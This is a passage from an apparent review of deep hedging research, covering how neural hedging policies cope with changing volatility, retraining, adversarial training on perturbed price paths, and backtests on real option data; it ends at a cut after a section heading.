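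The first four payoffs are convex, so their gamma never changes sign. The other six, which include a butterfly, a digital option and two barrier options, are not convex, and an error in volatility can affect their hedges much more. With 20 trading days left and the share at the strike, doubling volatility from 15% to 30% raises a call's delta only from 0.51 to 0.52. The backtest's digital option pays nothing if the share ends below 1.09 times its starting price and 0.02 if it ends above 1.11 times that price. When the share is halfway between these levels, also with 20 trading days left, the same doubling lowers the digital option's delta from 0.17 to 0.085. This sensitivity may explain why the choice of training simulator matters more for the six non-convex payoffs.

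In the 10% of test windows with the largest changes in volatility, measured by the ratio between the highest and lowest 21-day variance, the changing-regime network again did best overall. The Black–Scholes hedge with the fast-moving volatility beat the fixed-regime network on five of the ten payoffs in these windows, so a simple formula recalibrated daily did about as well as a neural network that had learned to rely on a fixed volatility.

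This evidence from real prices is useful, but there is less of it than the number of shares and dates suggests, because the 128-day windows overlap heavily and many shares become volatile at the same time. Ten years contain only about 20 windows that do not overlap.

The backtest also cannot show exactly why the changing-regime network did better. Its simulator may simply describe prices more accurately, because volatility changes in real markets. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that real data cannot directly validate stationary ambiguity, because it is a principle for designing simulators. The Black–Scholes hedges also differ from the networks because nobody trained them to minimise the risk measure used for the comparison.

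### Would daily retraining remove the difference?

The backtest is arguably unfair to the fixed-regime network, because a hedger could retrain it. Mueller and colleagues describe a procedure in which the hedger fits a new distribution of volatilities to recent returns each day, trains a new fixed-regime policy for the rest of the option's life, and uses only that policy's first trade. They expect a policy retrained this way to adapt better to the current regime.

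But they argue that this would generally not make the two approaches equivalent. In every new training run, the policy still learns that the hidden volatility will stay fixed until expiry and that uncertainty about it will shrink. A trader who refits the Black–Scholes model every morning is in the same position.

They expect the largest differences when the policy can trade options. Suppose recent volatility is 10% and the three-month call on a share at 100 trades at 2.99, an implied volatility of 15%. If volatility were sure to stay at 10%, the call would be worth 1.99, so a seller would make 1.00 on average. A policy retrained on recent returns would therefore tend to sell calls.

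Suppose a simulator starts with volatility at 10% and, with probability 0.01 each day, redraws it from the distribution in the first experiment. The average variance over the three months then corresponds to a volatility of 12.5%. The expected profit is only about half as large, and the risk is much higher. If volatility jumps to 30% the next day and stays there, the seller loses 2.99 per call on average. Retraining after the jump would come too late for the calls already sold.

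If the policy can trade only the share, the gap between the two methods may be much smaller. Today's hedge then depends mostly on the volatility expected until expiry, and a change from 10% to 12.5% hardly affects the delta of a call near its strike. The same change would matter more for the digital option. The result would also depend on how many recent returns the hedger uses and how wide a distribution the hedger fits to those returns. A wide distribution keeps the policy from relying too heavily on the latest estimate.

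Mueller and colleagues did not test daily retraining because it would require a separate policy for every share and hedging date. With about 100 shares and 2,500 trading days, each payoff would need at least 250,000 training runs, which they considered computationally prohibitive. Their argument that a difference would remain is logically sound, but their study does not show how large it would be.

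The closest evidence comes from yearly retraining on real option data, without a simulator. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained new policies to hedge S&P 500 calls for each test year from 2015 to 2023. These policies often had lower downside risk than a Black–Scholes hedge with implied volatility updated daily, but they lost this advantage on some measures in difficult years. In 2022 they did badly on days with adverse market conditions, and in 2023 their smaller hedges could increase the variance of results. Yearly retraining was therefore not enough to make them reliable. However, the training data ended a year before each test year began, because Zernikov used the year in between to select the model. Daily retraining on the latest prices might do better.

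## Experiments with recent data and deliberately perturbed price paths

Zernikov's policies learned from data that ended a year before each test began. A hedger who retrains more often still has to decide how much of the past to train on. Schneider and colleagues derive a bound that puts the shortage of recent data and the age of older data on one scale, and use it to decide how much to weight older data. They then train the policy on artificially worsened price paths to protect it from the remaining errors.

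### How much of the past to use

Suppose a hedger has N past price paths, each as long as the option's life and ordered from oldest to newest. Path n gets the weight wₙ, and the weights add up to 1. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions of paths is, roughly, the average distance by which one has to move the paths of the first to turn it into the second. Schneider and colleagues assume that the market's distribution moves by at most ρ from one path to the next. With a probability of at least 1 − β, the distance between the weighted sample and the distribution of the next path is then at most

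ε = ρ D + [c₂ M^(−ν) + √(ln(1/β) / (c₁ M))]^(1/p)

with D = [Σₙ wₙ (N − n + 1)^p]^(1/p) and M = 1 / Σₙ wₙ²

The first term is due to drift. Path n has age N − n + 1, so D is a kind of average age of the data. The second term is due to sampling and shrinks as the effective sample size M grows. The parameter p > 1 determines how heavily the largest distances count. The constants c₁, c₂ and ν depend on p and on the space of possible paths, with ν between 0 and ½.

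With p = 2 and equal weights on the last m paths, M = m and D = √((m + 1)(2m + 1)/6), which is 6.2 for 10 paths and 58.2 for 100. Going from 10 paths to 100 multiplies the effective sample size by 10 and the drift term by about 9.4, but reduces the sampling term to no less than 56% of its earlier value. The longer window gives a tighter bound only if ρ is less than about 0.8% of the sampling term for 10 paths. If the sampling term fell at the fastest rate the formula allows, the window that minimizes the bound would be about 43% shorter in a market that changed twice as fast.

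Other weights work better than a sharp cut-off. For p = 2, the guarantee is most reliable at a given distance when a path's weight falls with the square of its age until the weight reaches zero.

The bound is more useful as a guide than as a number to compute. It requires independent paths, but ten years of prices contain only about 84 separate 30-day paths. The value of ρ is also unknown, and it must cover the largest single change. If volatility can jump from 10% to 30% between two paths, as in the planted shifts of the previous section, ρ is so large that the bound is of little use for any window. Schneider and colleagues tried eleven values of the ratio ρ/ε and kept the one that worked best on later data.

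The ambiguity set contains all distributions within a distance ε of the weighted sample. If a policy's average loss is acceptable under the worst distribution in the set, then with probability at least 1 − β it is also acceptable in the next period. A worst-case volatility band applies the same reasoning to a range of volatilities instead of a set of distributions.

### How much a small perturbation costs

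An ordinary deep hedge can do badly even in a small ambiguity set. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, trained a network in the standard Heston setting, where the share starts at 100 and a typical daily move is about 1.3. They searched for the small changes to the price and variance paths that would raise the network's CVaR the most. Without changes, the CVaR was 1.93. It rose to 2.47 when paths could move by about 0.1 on average, and to about 8 when they could move by 0.5.

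A perturbed price path can stay within 0.5 of the original every day and still be much harder to hedge. Shifting the closing prices alternately up and down by 0.5 changes each daily move by 1. If the shifts are unrelated to the original moves, this raises volatility from 20% to about 25%, and searching for the worst days to shift can make the path even harder to hedge.

For perturbations below 0.1, He and colleagues found only minor changes in the paths' covariances and autocorrelations, which measure how closely prices on different days move together. A developer who checks a simulator against these statistics could accept either the original or the perturbed paths. However, the statistics describe price levels, which small daily reversals hardly affect. Comparing realised volatilities might have revealed more.

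These losses are not forecasts, because the search, unlike a real market, targets one particular network and uses the whole path, including the final price, to shift the early prices.

### Training on worsened paths

Adversarial training uses the same search to improve the policy. He and colleagues only move the paths. Schneider and colleagues also change the paths' probabilities, and give each kind of change its own budget. After a period of ordinary training, each step works as follows:

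1. The computer draws a batch of paths and calculates the policy's loss on each one. It also calculates how a small change in each day's price would alter that loss.
2. It raises the probability of paths with above-average losses and lowers the others. The budget τ limits how far the new probabilities may depart from the old ones, measured by relative entropy.
3. It moves each path in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The budget ε limits the average distance, and the paths whose losses are most sensitive move the furthest.
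4. It adjusts the policy to lower the loss on an equal mixture of the original and the worsened batch. The next step starts with a new search, because the improved policy has different weak points.

Suppose four equally likely paths have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 6, with an average of 3. Multiplying each probability by 1 + 0.2 × (loss − 3) gives new probabilities of 15%, 20%, 25% and 40%. This reweighting raises the average loss to 3.7 and uses a budget of τ = 0.067.

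For the third step, suppose a share closes at 100, 103 and 99, and a call with a strike of 100 expires worthless. The seller held 0.5 shares over the first interval and 0.8 over the second, and so lost 1.7 on the shares. Raising the middle price by 0.1 and lowering the last by 0.1 increases this loss to 1.81. The seller now buys the extra 0.3 shares at a higher price, just before a bigger fall. (The real calculation also takes into account that the policy would respond to the new prices.)

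For small budgets, Schneider and colleagues prove that the worst average loss is approximately

average loss + ε × sensitivity to price changes + √(2τ) × standard deviation of losses

In the example with four losses, the last term is 0.68, close to the actual increase of 0.70. Adversarial training therefore favors a policy whose losses are similar across paths and do not depend too much on the exact prices.

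He and colleagues trained one network against perturbations of 0.1. Under an attack of that size, its CVaR was 2.25, compared with 2.47 for the ordinary network. Under an attack of 0.5, its CVaR was 4.32, compared with about 8 for the ordinary network.

Adversarial training helped most when training data were scarce. With 5,000 training paths, ordinary networks had an average CVaR of 6.21 on new paths from the same simulator, while adversarially trained networks averaged 2.86. The worst network of each kind scored 10.62 and 3.60, respectively. With 100,000 paths, both methods averaged 1.95. The pattern was similar when He and colleagues randomly changed the simulator's parameters by up to 10%. Without trading costs, a desk that can generate as many paths as it likes therefore gains little from adversarial training if its simulator is nearly right. With trading costs of 0.5%, the adversarially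 trained networks still did better at 100,000 paths.

Training on 100,000 Heston paths took about 10 hours with the repeated search, about ten times as long as ordinary training. This matters to a trading desk that wants to retrain every day. Schneider and colleagues found that a single search step per update did as well as many steps in a Heston market that did not change.

### A market that becomes steadily more volatile

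Schneider and colleagues tested their method on eight successive blocks of 4,000 simulated Heston paths. From the first block to the last, long-run volatility rose from 20% to 40% and the price trend from zero to 20% a year. The policies hedged a call with the share and an instrument linked to variance, and could observe the current variance. The policies trained on the first five blocks. The researchers used the sixth to choose the data weights and the budgets, and the last two for testing.

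The table shows CVaR at the 95% level:

| Training | CVaR, seventh block | CVaR, eighth block | Mean loss, eighth block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.95 | 8.99 | 4.53 |
| Plain, recent data weighted more | 7.74 | 8.71 | 4.53 |
| Perturbed | 6.64 | 7.27 | 4.57 |
| Perturbed, recent data weighted more | 6.60 | 7.22 | 4.58 |

Perturbation lowered CVaR in the last block by 19%, and weighting recent data more heavily lowered it by 3%. Once the paths were perturbed, the weighting changed CVaR by only 0.05, well within the variation between training runs. Both kinds of perturbation contributed. With equal data weights, changing only the probabilities gave a CVaR of 8.13, and moving only the paths gave 7.81.

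These percentages understate the improvement, as in Mueller and colleagues' tests, because the risk includes the option's whole payoff. The excess of CVaR over the mean loss fell by about 41%, from 4.46 with plain training to 2.64 with both measures.

Weighting by recency only partly replaces recalibration. Even the newest training block has a long-run volatility of 33%, and the weighted sample still includes older, calmer blocks. A desk that refitted its simulator after every block could train at the seventh block's volatility of 38% before hedging in the eighth. Schneider and colleagues did not test this. Their experiment shows that perturbation helps a policy whose training data are three blocks old, but not how much it would add to daily or weekly recalibration.

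The steady rise in volatility also makes it easier to choose good budgets, because by the sixth block the market has already moved in the direction it will keep going. In a market that switches back and forth, the selection period may favour too much or too little protection.

### Tests with parameters and prices from real shares

Lütkebohmert, Schmidt and Sester tested a simpler form of protection in *Robust deep hedging*. They used a family of models in which the price trend and the volatility depend on the share price, and estimated its five parameters repeatedly from 250-day windows of data since 2008. The lowest and highest estimates of each parameter set the bounds of an interval. In training, the simulator drew new values from these intervals at every time step.

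The policies hedged a put on the average price over 30 trading days for 20 large US companies, starting on 9 March 2020, during the pandemic crash. The error is the final difference between hedge and payoff, divided by the price of the hedge. It averaged 0.90 for policies trained on the parameter intervals and 5.89 for policies trained on the latest parameter estimates alone. Holding the price-trend parameters fixed made almost no difference, but holding one of the volatility parameters fixed raised the error to 5.14.

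This is a large improvement, but all 20 shares went through the same crash, so the result is close to a single observation. Training also sets the premium, and more volatile simulated paths normally raise it. A higher premium covers more of the payoff in a crash and also makes the error smaller as a fraction of the price. Part of the gain may therefore come from charging more rather than trading better.

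He and colleagues repeated the comparison for Apple, Amazon, Berkshire Hathaway, Google and Microsoft. In the first 30 trading days from 9 March, the intervals again helped for all five. The researchers then used 300 overlapping windows of real prices from March 2020 to September 2021. They measured entropic risk, a convex risk measure in which the weight of a loss grows exponentially with its size. The averages over the five shares were:

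| Training data | Plain training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Latest parameter estimates | 0.275 | 0.218 |
| Intervals of past estimates | 0.299 | 0.308 |

Adversarial training on the latest estimates gave the best results for all five shares. The intervals helped only for Microsoft, and adding adversarial training to them made the results worse for every share. According to He and colleagues, parameters from old data may no longer describe the market, so training on them may make the policy cautious about the wrong things.

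The result is valuable because it uses real prices, but only about a dozen of the 300 windows do not overlap. The "latest" estimates date from before the crash and stayed fixed during the 18 months of testing. Refitting them during that time might have reduced the advantage of adversarial training.

Schneider and colleagues studied the same five companies with later data. They fitted models from the same family to prices from 2008–2019 for training, 2020–2023 for selection and 2024–2025 for testing. For each share, they trained policies both on the last estimate from the training period and on all past estimates, which gave ten comparisons. Adversarial training lowered the test risk in six comparisons and raised it slightly in one, from 0.170 to 0.172. In the other three, the selection step resulted in no perturbation. The largest of the six reductions was for Google, from 0.339 to 0.302,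 while one for Amazon was only from 0.296 to 0.294.

The study simulated all its test paths from the fitted models. It therefore tests what happens when parameters change as much as they did for real shares, while the form of the model stays correct. The models contain no jumps, so a policy that fails when prices jump could still score well.

Other researchers let a second network generate the difficult paths. *Adversarial Deep Hedging* (2023) trains a price generator and a hedger against each other, so nobody has to specify a price model. Limmer and Horvath's *Robust Hedging GANs* (2024) takes a related approach, and He and colleagues describe it as penalising deviations from a reference distribution.

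In *Towards a fast and robust deep hedging approach*, Schmid and Oeltz (2025) address the shortage of recent data by training one network on paths from several volatility models, together with a short list of numbers that adapts the network to each model. When the market changes, the hedger refits only these numbers, which is faster than retraining the network and should need less new data. This probably works only if the new market resembles some mixture of the models used in training.

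### Removing the price trend from the simulator

A share's price trend is particularly hard to estimate from recent data. With a volatility of 20%, an estimate from even ten years of prices has a standard error of about 6 percentage points a year. A policy trained in a simulator with a rising share price learns to hold extra shares to profit from the trend. If the trend was an accident of the sample, those extra shares only add risk.

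In a follow-up to deep hedging from 2021, Buehler and colleagues separate this bet from the hedge. They first train a policy that has no option to hedge and can only try to make money. They then reduce the weight of the paths on which it gains and increase the weight of those on which it loses. If the policy maximises an exponential utility and trading is free, the new weight of a path is proportional to

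old weight × exp(−λ × trading gain)

where λ measures risk aversion. After the reweighting, no trading strategy makes money on average, and the hedger trains the real policy on the reweighted paths.

Suppose a share priced at 100 has a 60% chance of moving to 110 and otherwise falls to 90. With λ = 0.1, the policy without an option buys 0.20 shares. Reweighting the two outcomes using that policy's gains and losses gives each a probability of exactly 50%. The seller of a call with a strike of 100 would hold 0.70 shares in the original simulator and 0.50 after the reweighting, a difference of the same 0.20 shares. Buehler and colleagues show that, with exponential utility and no trading costs, the best position always splits this way into a hedge and a bet that does not depend on the option.

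When trading is costly, the method only has to reduce expected gains until they no longer exceed the costs. It requires only sample paths, so it also works with neural network simulators.

The same correction applies to options that the policy can trade. Implied volatility is usually higher than realised volatility, so a simulator fitted to past data tends to make selling options look profitable. Reweighting removes this profit by giving volatile paths more weight. A hedger who believes this profit is real and lasting gives up some income but gets a hedge that does not depend on that belief.

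Removing the trend does not correct other errors in the simulator. Reweighting can make a crash more likely only if some of the simulated paths contain one.

### What caution costs in calm markets

Herrmann and colleagues objected that worst-case volatility bands make options too expensive to sell. Robust training could likewise produce a hedge that is too cautious in ordinary times. *Robust deep hedging* has the clearest evidence of this drawback. In three calmer periods after the 2020 crash, the average error was 0.56 with parameter intervals and 0.44 with the latest estimates. The largest errors were 2.92 and 0.96, respectively.

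Judged only by average errors, the intervals are worth using if a month like March 2020 occurs more often than about once in 45 such periods, or roughly once every five years. This rough calculation assumes that one crash is typical and ignores any customers the seller loses by charging more.

Adversarial training worsened hedging less in simulations. In He and colleagues' Heston market, the network trained against perturbations of 0.1 had a CVaR of 1.98 without an attack, compared with 1.93 for an ordinary network. Schneider and colleagues found no such decline in an unchanging Heston market. Their selection step chose a small budget for moving paths and none for changing their probabilities. CVaR fell from 3.63 to 3.54, and the mean loss stayed at 2.20.

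Trading costs made the choice of perturbation more important. In the market with rising volatility and costs of 0.5%, moving paths without changing their probabilities gave a worse CVaR than plain training. Using both kinds of perturbation lowered CVaR in the last block by 6.6%, about a third of the improvement without trading costs, and the resulting policy's trading costs were higher than those of the policy from plain training.

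The parameter intervals were probably more expensive in calm markets because they always include the most extreme estimates since 2008. Schneider and colleagues instead choose their budgets on a separate selection period, which can reduce the protection to zero. This keeps the cost down, but the result depends on the period chosen. For all five shares, the selection years 2020–2023 were more volatile than the test years, so the budgets were already set for worse conditions. A hedger who chooses the budgets in a calm year may have little protection in the next crash.

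## Tests of refitted models and learned hedges on real option markets

Recorded option prices show how implied volatilities moved after each refit, whereas a simulator generates those moves from assumptions. But the records are short, and options on the same index share the same price history, so a test with thousands of contracts may cover only 15 or 16 separate periods.

### Formulas refitted every week or year

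A local volatility model can fit nearly every option price on a given day. Dumas, Fleming and Whaley (1998), in *Implied Volatility Functions*, refitted such models to S&P 500 options every week from June 1988 to December 1993 and used each fit for pricing and hedging the following week. The models did no better than a simple rule that smooths Black–Scholes implied volatilities across strikes and expiries. This suggests that much of the models' closer fit was to noise or to features that soon disappeared. It isn't evidence against refitting, because the simple rule needs weekly refits too. The study includes nearly 300 weekly tests, far more than studies of learned hedges usually have.

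A hedger can also leave the pricing model alone and refit only the hedge. The holding that minimises the variance of the daily result corrects delta for the tendency of implied volatility to rise when an index falls. It is approximately

delta + vega × Cov(change in volatility, change in price) / Var(change in price)

In the earlier example of the three-month call, this correction lowered the holding from 0.52 to about 0.42. Hull and White (2017), in *Optimal Delta Hedging for Options*, estimate the correction from past option prices, using

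corrected delta = delta + vega / (S√T) × (a + b × delta + c × delta²)

where T is the time to expiry. They re-estimate a, b and c over a rolling window. On S&P 500 options, this rule hedged better than stochastic volatility models recalibrated every day. Three numbers fitted to hedging results were worth more than a whole model fitted to prices.

Zernikov tested a simple version of the correction on S&P 500 calls, estimating a, b and c from the previous year alone and keeping them fixed for the test year. The hedger in this study owns the call and sells the index against it. The table compares the variance of the 21-day result with that of a Black–Scholes hedge using implied volatility updated daily. It also includes the neural policies Zernikov retrained for each year.

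| Test year | Yearly refitted correction | Yearly retrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −17% | −16% |
| 2016 | +3% | −3% |
| 2017 | +57% | +21% |
| 2018 | −21% | +1% |
| 2019 | −30% | −17% |
| 2020 | −39% | −1% |
| 2021 | +58% | +15% |
| 2022 | +3% | −11% |
| 2023 | +31% | +69% |

Over the nine years, the gains and losses from the refitted correction almost cancelled out. Only the 2018 reduction and the 2021 and 2023 increases were statistically significant at the 5% level.

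The correction depends on a relation that can change after the refit. In 2023, the correlation between index returns and changes in implied volatility was only −0.08, and index moves alone explained 86% of the changes in option prices. A hedger who still expected implied volatility to offset part of a call's losses sold too little of the index. In the example of the three-month call, if implied volatility stops moving with the share, a holding of 0.42 instead of 0.52 leaves 0.10 of every price move unhedged. An outdated correction can therefore leave an error as large as the uncorrected holding did while the relation held.

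### A policy trained on 251 calibrations

Instead of relying on the latest fit, a hedger can train one policy on many past fits. Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026), in *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for S&P 500 options. They calibrated the Heston model separately on each of the 251 trading days of 2018, using about 220 option quotes a day. The parameters varied widely:

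| Heston parameter | Permitted range | Range of daily fits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of mean reversion | 1 to 8 | 1.00 to 7.37 | 4.10 |
| Long-run variance | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.038 to 0.075 | 0.047 |
| Size of fluctuations in variance | 0.1 to 3 | 0.37 to 3.00 | 1.24 |
| Current variance | 0.001 to 0.10 | 0.0012 to 0.10 | 0.023 |
| Correlation of price and variance | −0.9 to −0.1 | −0.90 to −0.63 | −0.81 |

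The model allows the current variance to change, and its range corresponds to volatilities from 3.5% to 32%. But the model treats the other four parameters as constants. Depending on the fitted speed, half of a shock to variance fades in anywhere from about five weeks to about eight months. Four of the five parameters reached a limit on at least one day, so the best fit on those days probably lay outside the permitted range. Some of the variation may also be noise, since different combinations of parameters can fit option prices almost equally well.

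These changes affect the hedge. The average option in the test had 268 days to expiry, and the longer option used to hedge it had 448. If both implied volatilities moved by the same amount, the vega hedge would need about 0.77 of the longer option for each option hedged. In the Heston model, a shock to variance fades, so it affects the shorter option's implied volatility more. A rough calculation from the speed of mean reversion alone gives a hedge of about 0.95 at the slowest fitted speed and 1.29 at the fastest. A trader who followed each day's calibration exactly might have traded a lot of options just because the fitted speed had changed.

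Colombi and colleagues generated 360,000 training paths, divided equally among the 251 parameter sets. Each path lasted 60 trading days, and the policy traded the index and the longer option once a day. Trading costs were 0.01% of the value traded for the index and 1% for the option. Training maximised the average profit minus a penalty for variance. The policy's inputs were the index level, both option prices, both times to expiry and its own holdings, but not the Heston variance or any other parameter.

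Option prices rise with implied volatility, so the policy can respond to a new market without retraining, but only in the way it learned from the 2018 calibrations. In a simpler Heston market with no trading costs, a policy with these inputs almost matched the hedge derived from the model's equations, a hedge that requires the variance as an input.

### Results from 2019 to 2022

Colombi and colleagues then used the policy on market data from January 2019 to July 2022 without refitting the simulator or retraining the policy. The test covers 1,193 episodes, each with a different option or period, in 15 non-overlapping windows of 60 trading days. All the options started with strikes close to the index level. The researchers compared the policy with a Black–Scholes delta hedge, which trades only the index, and a Black–Scholes delta-vega hedge, which also trades the longer option. The table shows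 the standard deviation of profit and loss as a percentage of the starting index level:

| Year | Windows | Episodes | Delta | Delta-vega | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 188 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 2020 | 4 | 211 | 2.18 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 2021 | 4 | 445 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 2022 | 3 | 349 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| All | 15 | 1,193 | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

On new paths from the simulator, the learned policy also had a standard deviation of 0.48, so there was no sim-to-real gap by this measure. The match is partly a coincidence, because the results for individual years range from 0.31 to 0.72.

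The policy's advantage over the delta-vega hedge comes mainly from 2020, the year of the pandemic crash. In the other years combined, the delta-vega hedge's standard deviation was 28% below the delta hedge's, while the learned policy's was 19% below. In 2021, when the market was calm, the delta-vega hedge also had a higher average profit (0.17 compared with 0.09) and a better score on the training objective. In 2022, the policy scored best on this objective despite its larger spread, because its average profit was higher. This is weak evidence, since Colombi and colleagues say that the average profits over the whole sample cannot be distinguished from zero.

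The difference was largest in the tail. CVaR at the 95% level was 4.78 for the delta hedge, 1.84 for the delta-vega hedge and 0.97 for the learned policy. The delta hedge's worst 5% of episodes all occurred in 2020, as did 45 of the delta-vega hedge's 60 worst, but only about a third of the learned policy's worst episodes occurred that year.

The policy did well in the crash because it owned more options. It held less of the index than the delta-vega hedge and more of the longer option, an average of 0.77 compared with 0.70. It held more because of the Heston model, in which the shorter option's implied volatility reacts more to a shock. On the simulated test paths the Heston hedge would have held 0.96 of the longer option, but trading costs led the policy to hold less. In 2020 the policy held 20% more of the longer option than the delta-vega hedge, which left it with a positive vega equal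 to about 18% of the sold option's vega. If both implied volatilities rise by ten points, a surplus of this size earns roughly 0.5% of the index level.

So the policy learned something in its simulator that was useful in the market. It also had an exposure to volatility, which made money when volatility jumped but could lose money in a long calm period. The policy could not have learned this exposure as a bet on market trends, because Colombi and colleagues trained it on paths with no price trend or insurance premium to exploit. Buehler and colleagues' reweighting method is also meant to remove such opportunities from the training paths.

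Total costs were almost equal, at 0.059 for the policy and 0.060 for the delta-vega hedge, so savings on trading costs don't explain the result either. Costs mattered more in a separate simulation in which option trades cost 5%. The policy spent 0.25 on trading options and had an average loss of 0.28, while the delta-vega hedge spent 0.66 and had an average loss of 0.70. This partly addresses Herrmann and Muhle-Karbe's concern about the cost of frequent delta-vega trades, since the policy learned to trade less when option trades were expensive.

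### Policies retrained every week or every year

Colombi and colleagues did not test whether newer calibrations would have helped in 2021 or 2022. The most direct test of retraining used American puts, which give the holder the right to sell a share at the strike on any day up to expiry. In *Hedging American Put Options with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pickard, Wredenhagen and colleagues trained hedging policies on a stochastic volatility model calibrated to market data. In the follow-up, *Optimizing Deep Reinforcement Learning for American Put Option Hedging* (2024), Pickard, Wredenhagen and Lawryshyn recalibrated the model every week and trained new policies on it. The weekly policies hedged better than policies trained only once, on the day the option was sold.

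Mueller and colleagues considered this comparison too computationally demanding to run every day for 100 shares. Weekly retraining takes about 13 runs for a three-month option, compared with about 63 for daily retraining. The result supports combining recalibration with retraining, but it does not show which of the two helped. A policy trained in the eighth week has newer parameters, and its training can also concentrate on the remaining weeks. Retraining every week on the original calibration would separate these effects.

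Pickard and colleagues also found that both kinds of policy beat the Black–Scholes delta hedge at trading costs of 1% and 3%. The delta hedge is easy to beat at such costs because it doesn't take them into account. In Colombi and colleagues' test, the daily delta hedge traded about 2.6 units of the index per option over 60 days. At a trading cost of 1%, this would have cost about 2.6% of the index level, more than twice the standard deviation of the hedge's results.

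Zernikov's study provides indirect evidence on yearly retraining. Its policies learn from recorded option prices and usually sell less of the index than Black–Scholes does. Zernikov also used each year's policy, unchanged, in every later year up to 2023. Across these 36 combinations of policy and later year, the old policies had a lower variance than Black–Scholes in only five and a significantly higher variance in 16. In the first year after selection, the policies had a lower variance in five of nine cases and a significantly higher one only in 2023.

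Retraining therefore seems to help, but the comparison is tilted in its favour because eight of the 36 combinations fall in 2023, when even the newest policy had a variance 69% above that of Black–Scholes. Protection against losses also lasted much longer than these figures suggest, since downside variance, which counts only bad outcomes, was below that of Black–Scholes in 27 of the 36 combinations.

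Yearly retraining did not prevent the failure in 2022 either. The index fell by 19.9% that year, and on 55% of the hedging days the index and the call fell together. On those days the policy's smaller short position recovered only 92% of the average loss on the call, while the Black–Scholes hedge recovered about 101%. Rising implied volatility offset just 8% of the loss from falling index levels. The policy did significantly worse than Black–Scholes on its training objective, which penalises daily losses, as it did in two more training runs with different random starting points. The refitted Hull–White correction also did significantly worse on this measure. It used data from 2021, while the policy's training data ended in 2020, but the newer data could not help because the relation between the index and implied volatility changed during the test year.

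To see what the networks had learned, Zernikov searched for short formulas that reproduce their hedges. For 2016, with m the ratio of the index's forward price to the strike and σ the implied volatility, one formula was

hedge = delta + σ (eᵐ − 2.949)

When the forward price (the price agreed today for delivery at expiry) equals the strike and implied volatility is 20%, the formula lowers the hedge by 0.046. The 2017 formula lowers it by 0.045 and the 2019 formula by 0.063. Retraining thus changed these corrections only slightly, as one would expect when the training sample keeps adding new years to old ones. This may explain why the policies were slow to adapt.

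The formulas were often better than the networks they imitated. They lowered CVaR significantly relative to Black–Scholes in six of the nine years, compared with one year for the networks. This suggests that some of each network's detail was noise from training, which the formulas left out. But the formulas also failed on daily losses in 2022 and on variance in 2023, and simplifying a policy cannot fix its reliance on a market relation that no longer holds.

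### Training directly on recorded prices

A hedger might avoid a simulator's errors by training on recorded prices instead. Colombi and colleagues describe Mikkilä and Kanniainen's *Empirical Deep Hedging* (2023) as the most systematic comparison of the two approaches. Mikkilä and Kanniainen trained one policy on simulated data and another on recorded intraday S&P 500 data, and the second performed better. Recorded prices include jumps that simple simulators leave out, but only those that occurred in the sample. Colombi and colleagues still prefer simulation because it can supply any number of paths from any regime and lets them check the policy in a market they fully understand before using it in a real one.

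Recorded data can be scarce even when a data set looks large. In *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions*, Kumar (2026) trained three networks on 8,922 episodes of Bitcoin option data, each with at most 24 hourly steps. The data cover only one day per month because those days were free. Kumar compared the networks with Black–Scholes and the 1997 Whalley–Wilmott rule, under which the hedger trades only when the holding differs from delta by more than a certain limit. The limit is wider when trading is expensive or gamma is high.

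The networks did worse than both formulas, losing an average of $47 to $51 per episode, compared with $39 for the Black–Scholes hedge and $30 for the Whalley–Wilmott rule. They traded at almost every step, about 20 times per episode, although two of them had an explicit penalty for trading. The Whalley–Wilmott rule traded 2.5 times per episode. Kumar suggests that the networks had too little data and that their design made it hard to learn not to trade.

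The result doesn't show that learned hedges fail in general, because Kumar chose the width of the band by inspection and the test period included a strong rise in the price of Bitcoin. In a calmer period in 2023, the Whalley–Wilmott rule had a slightly worse average result than Black–Scholes, though its trading costs were still lower. But the study shows why a fair test needs a benchmark designed for trading costs. Most comparisons with the plain Black–Scholes delta don't show whether a network has learned more than an old formula like Whalley–Wilmott already provides.

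### How few separate periods these tests contain

Kumar's test has 11,546 episodes from only 16 days. If Bitcoin rises sharply on one of those days, most call sellers lose money at the same time, whatever their strikes. Kumar therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole days rather than single episodes. The Whalley–Wilmott rule's average advantage of $8.66 over Black–Scholes has a 95% interval from −$3.36 to $20.74, so it could be due to chance. Its $17.08 advantage over one of the networks has an interval from $4.91 to $30.39.

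The same problem affects Colombi and colleagues' 1,193 episodes, about 80 per window. If the results of any two episodes in the same window have a correlation of 0.5, the full sample is as informative about the average result as roughly 30 independent episodes. If the correlation is close to 1, the equivalent number falls to about 15.

Tail measures are even less certain. The worst 5% of 15 windows is less than one window, so the learned policy's low CVaR depends largely on how it did in a single crash. The difference in standard deviations, 0.48 compared with 0.56, is also small for a sample of this size. If each window counts as one observation, results are normally distributed and the two hedges' results have a correlation of 0.8, detecting this difference with reasonable confidence would take about 70 windows, or more than 16 years of data. The market might change so much in that time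 that the result would no longer apply.

*A Risk Sensitive Contract-unified Reinforcement Learning Approach for Option Hedging* (2024) tested policies over a single quarter, from October 2017 to the start of January 2018. It used S&P 500 puts with strikes at least 20% below the index and no more than 30 days to expiry. Such puts mainly protect their owners against a crash, and none occurred in that quarter. The test can therefore show how well a policy handles small daily changes in the value of these puts, but not how well it handles the large losses that make them risky to sell.

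Adding more shares or strikes does little to solve the problem, because a crash affects most of them at once. Testing in separate decades helps more, and so do shorter hedging periods like those Dumas and colleagues used, though short periods may miss errors that build up over an option's life. Zernikov's test is the longest described here of a learned hedge on option prices. It covers nine years, each with at most 12 non-overlapping windows of 21 trading days. Mueller and colleagues' backtest on S&P 100 shares covers ten years, but it uses longer hedges and no option prices.

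### Why a more realistic simulator may not give a better hedge

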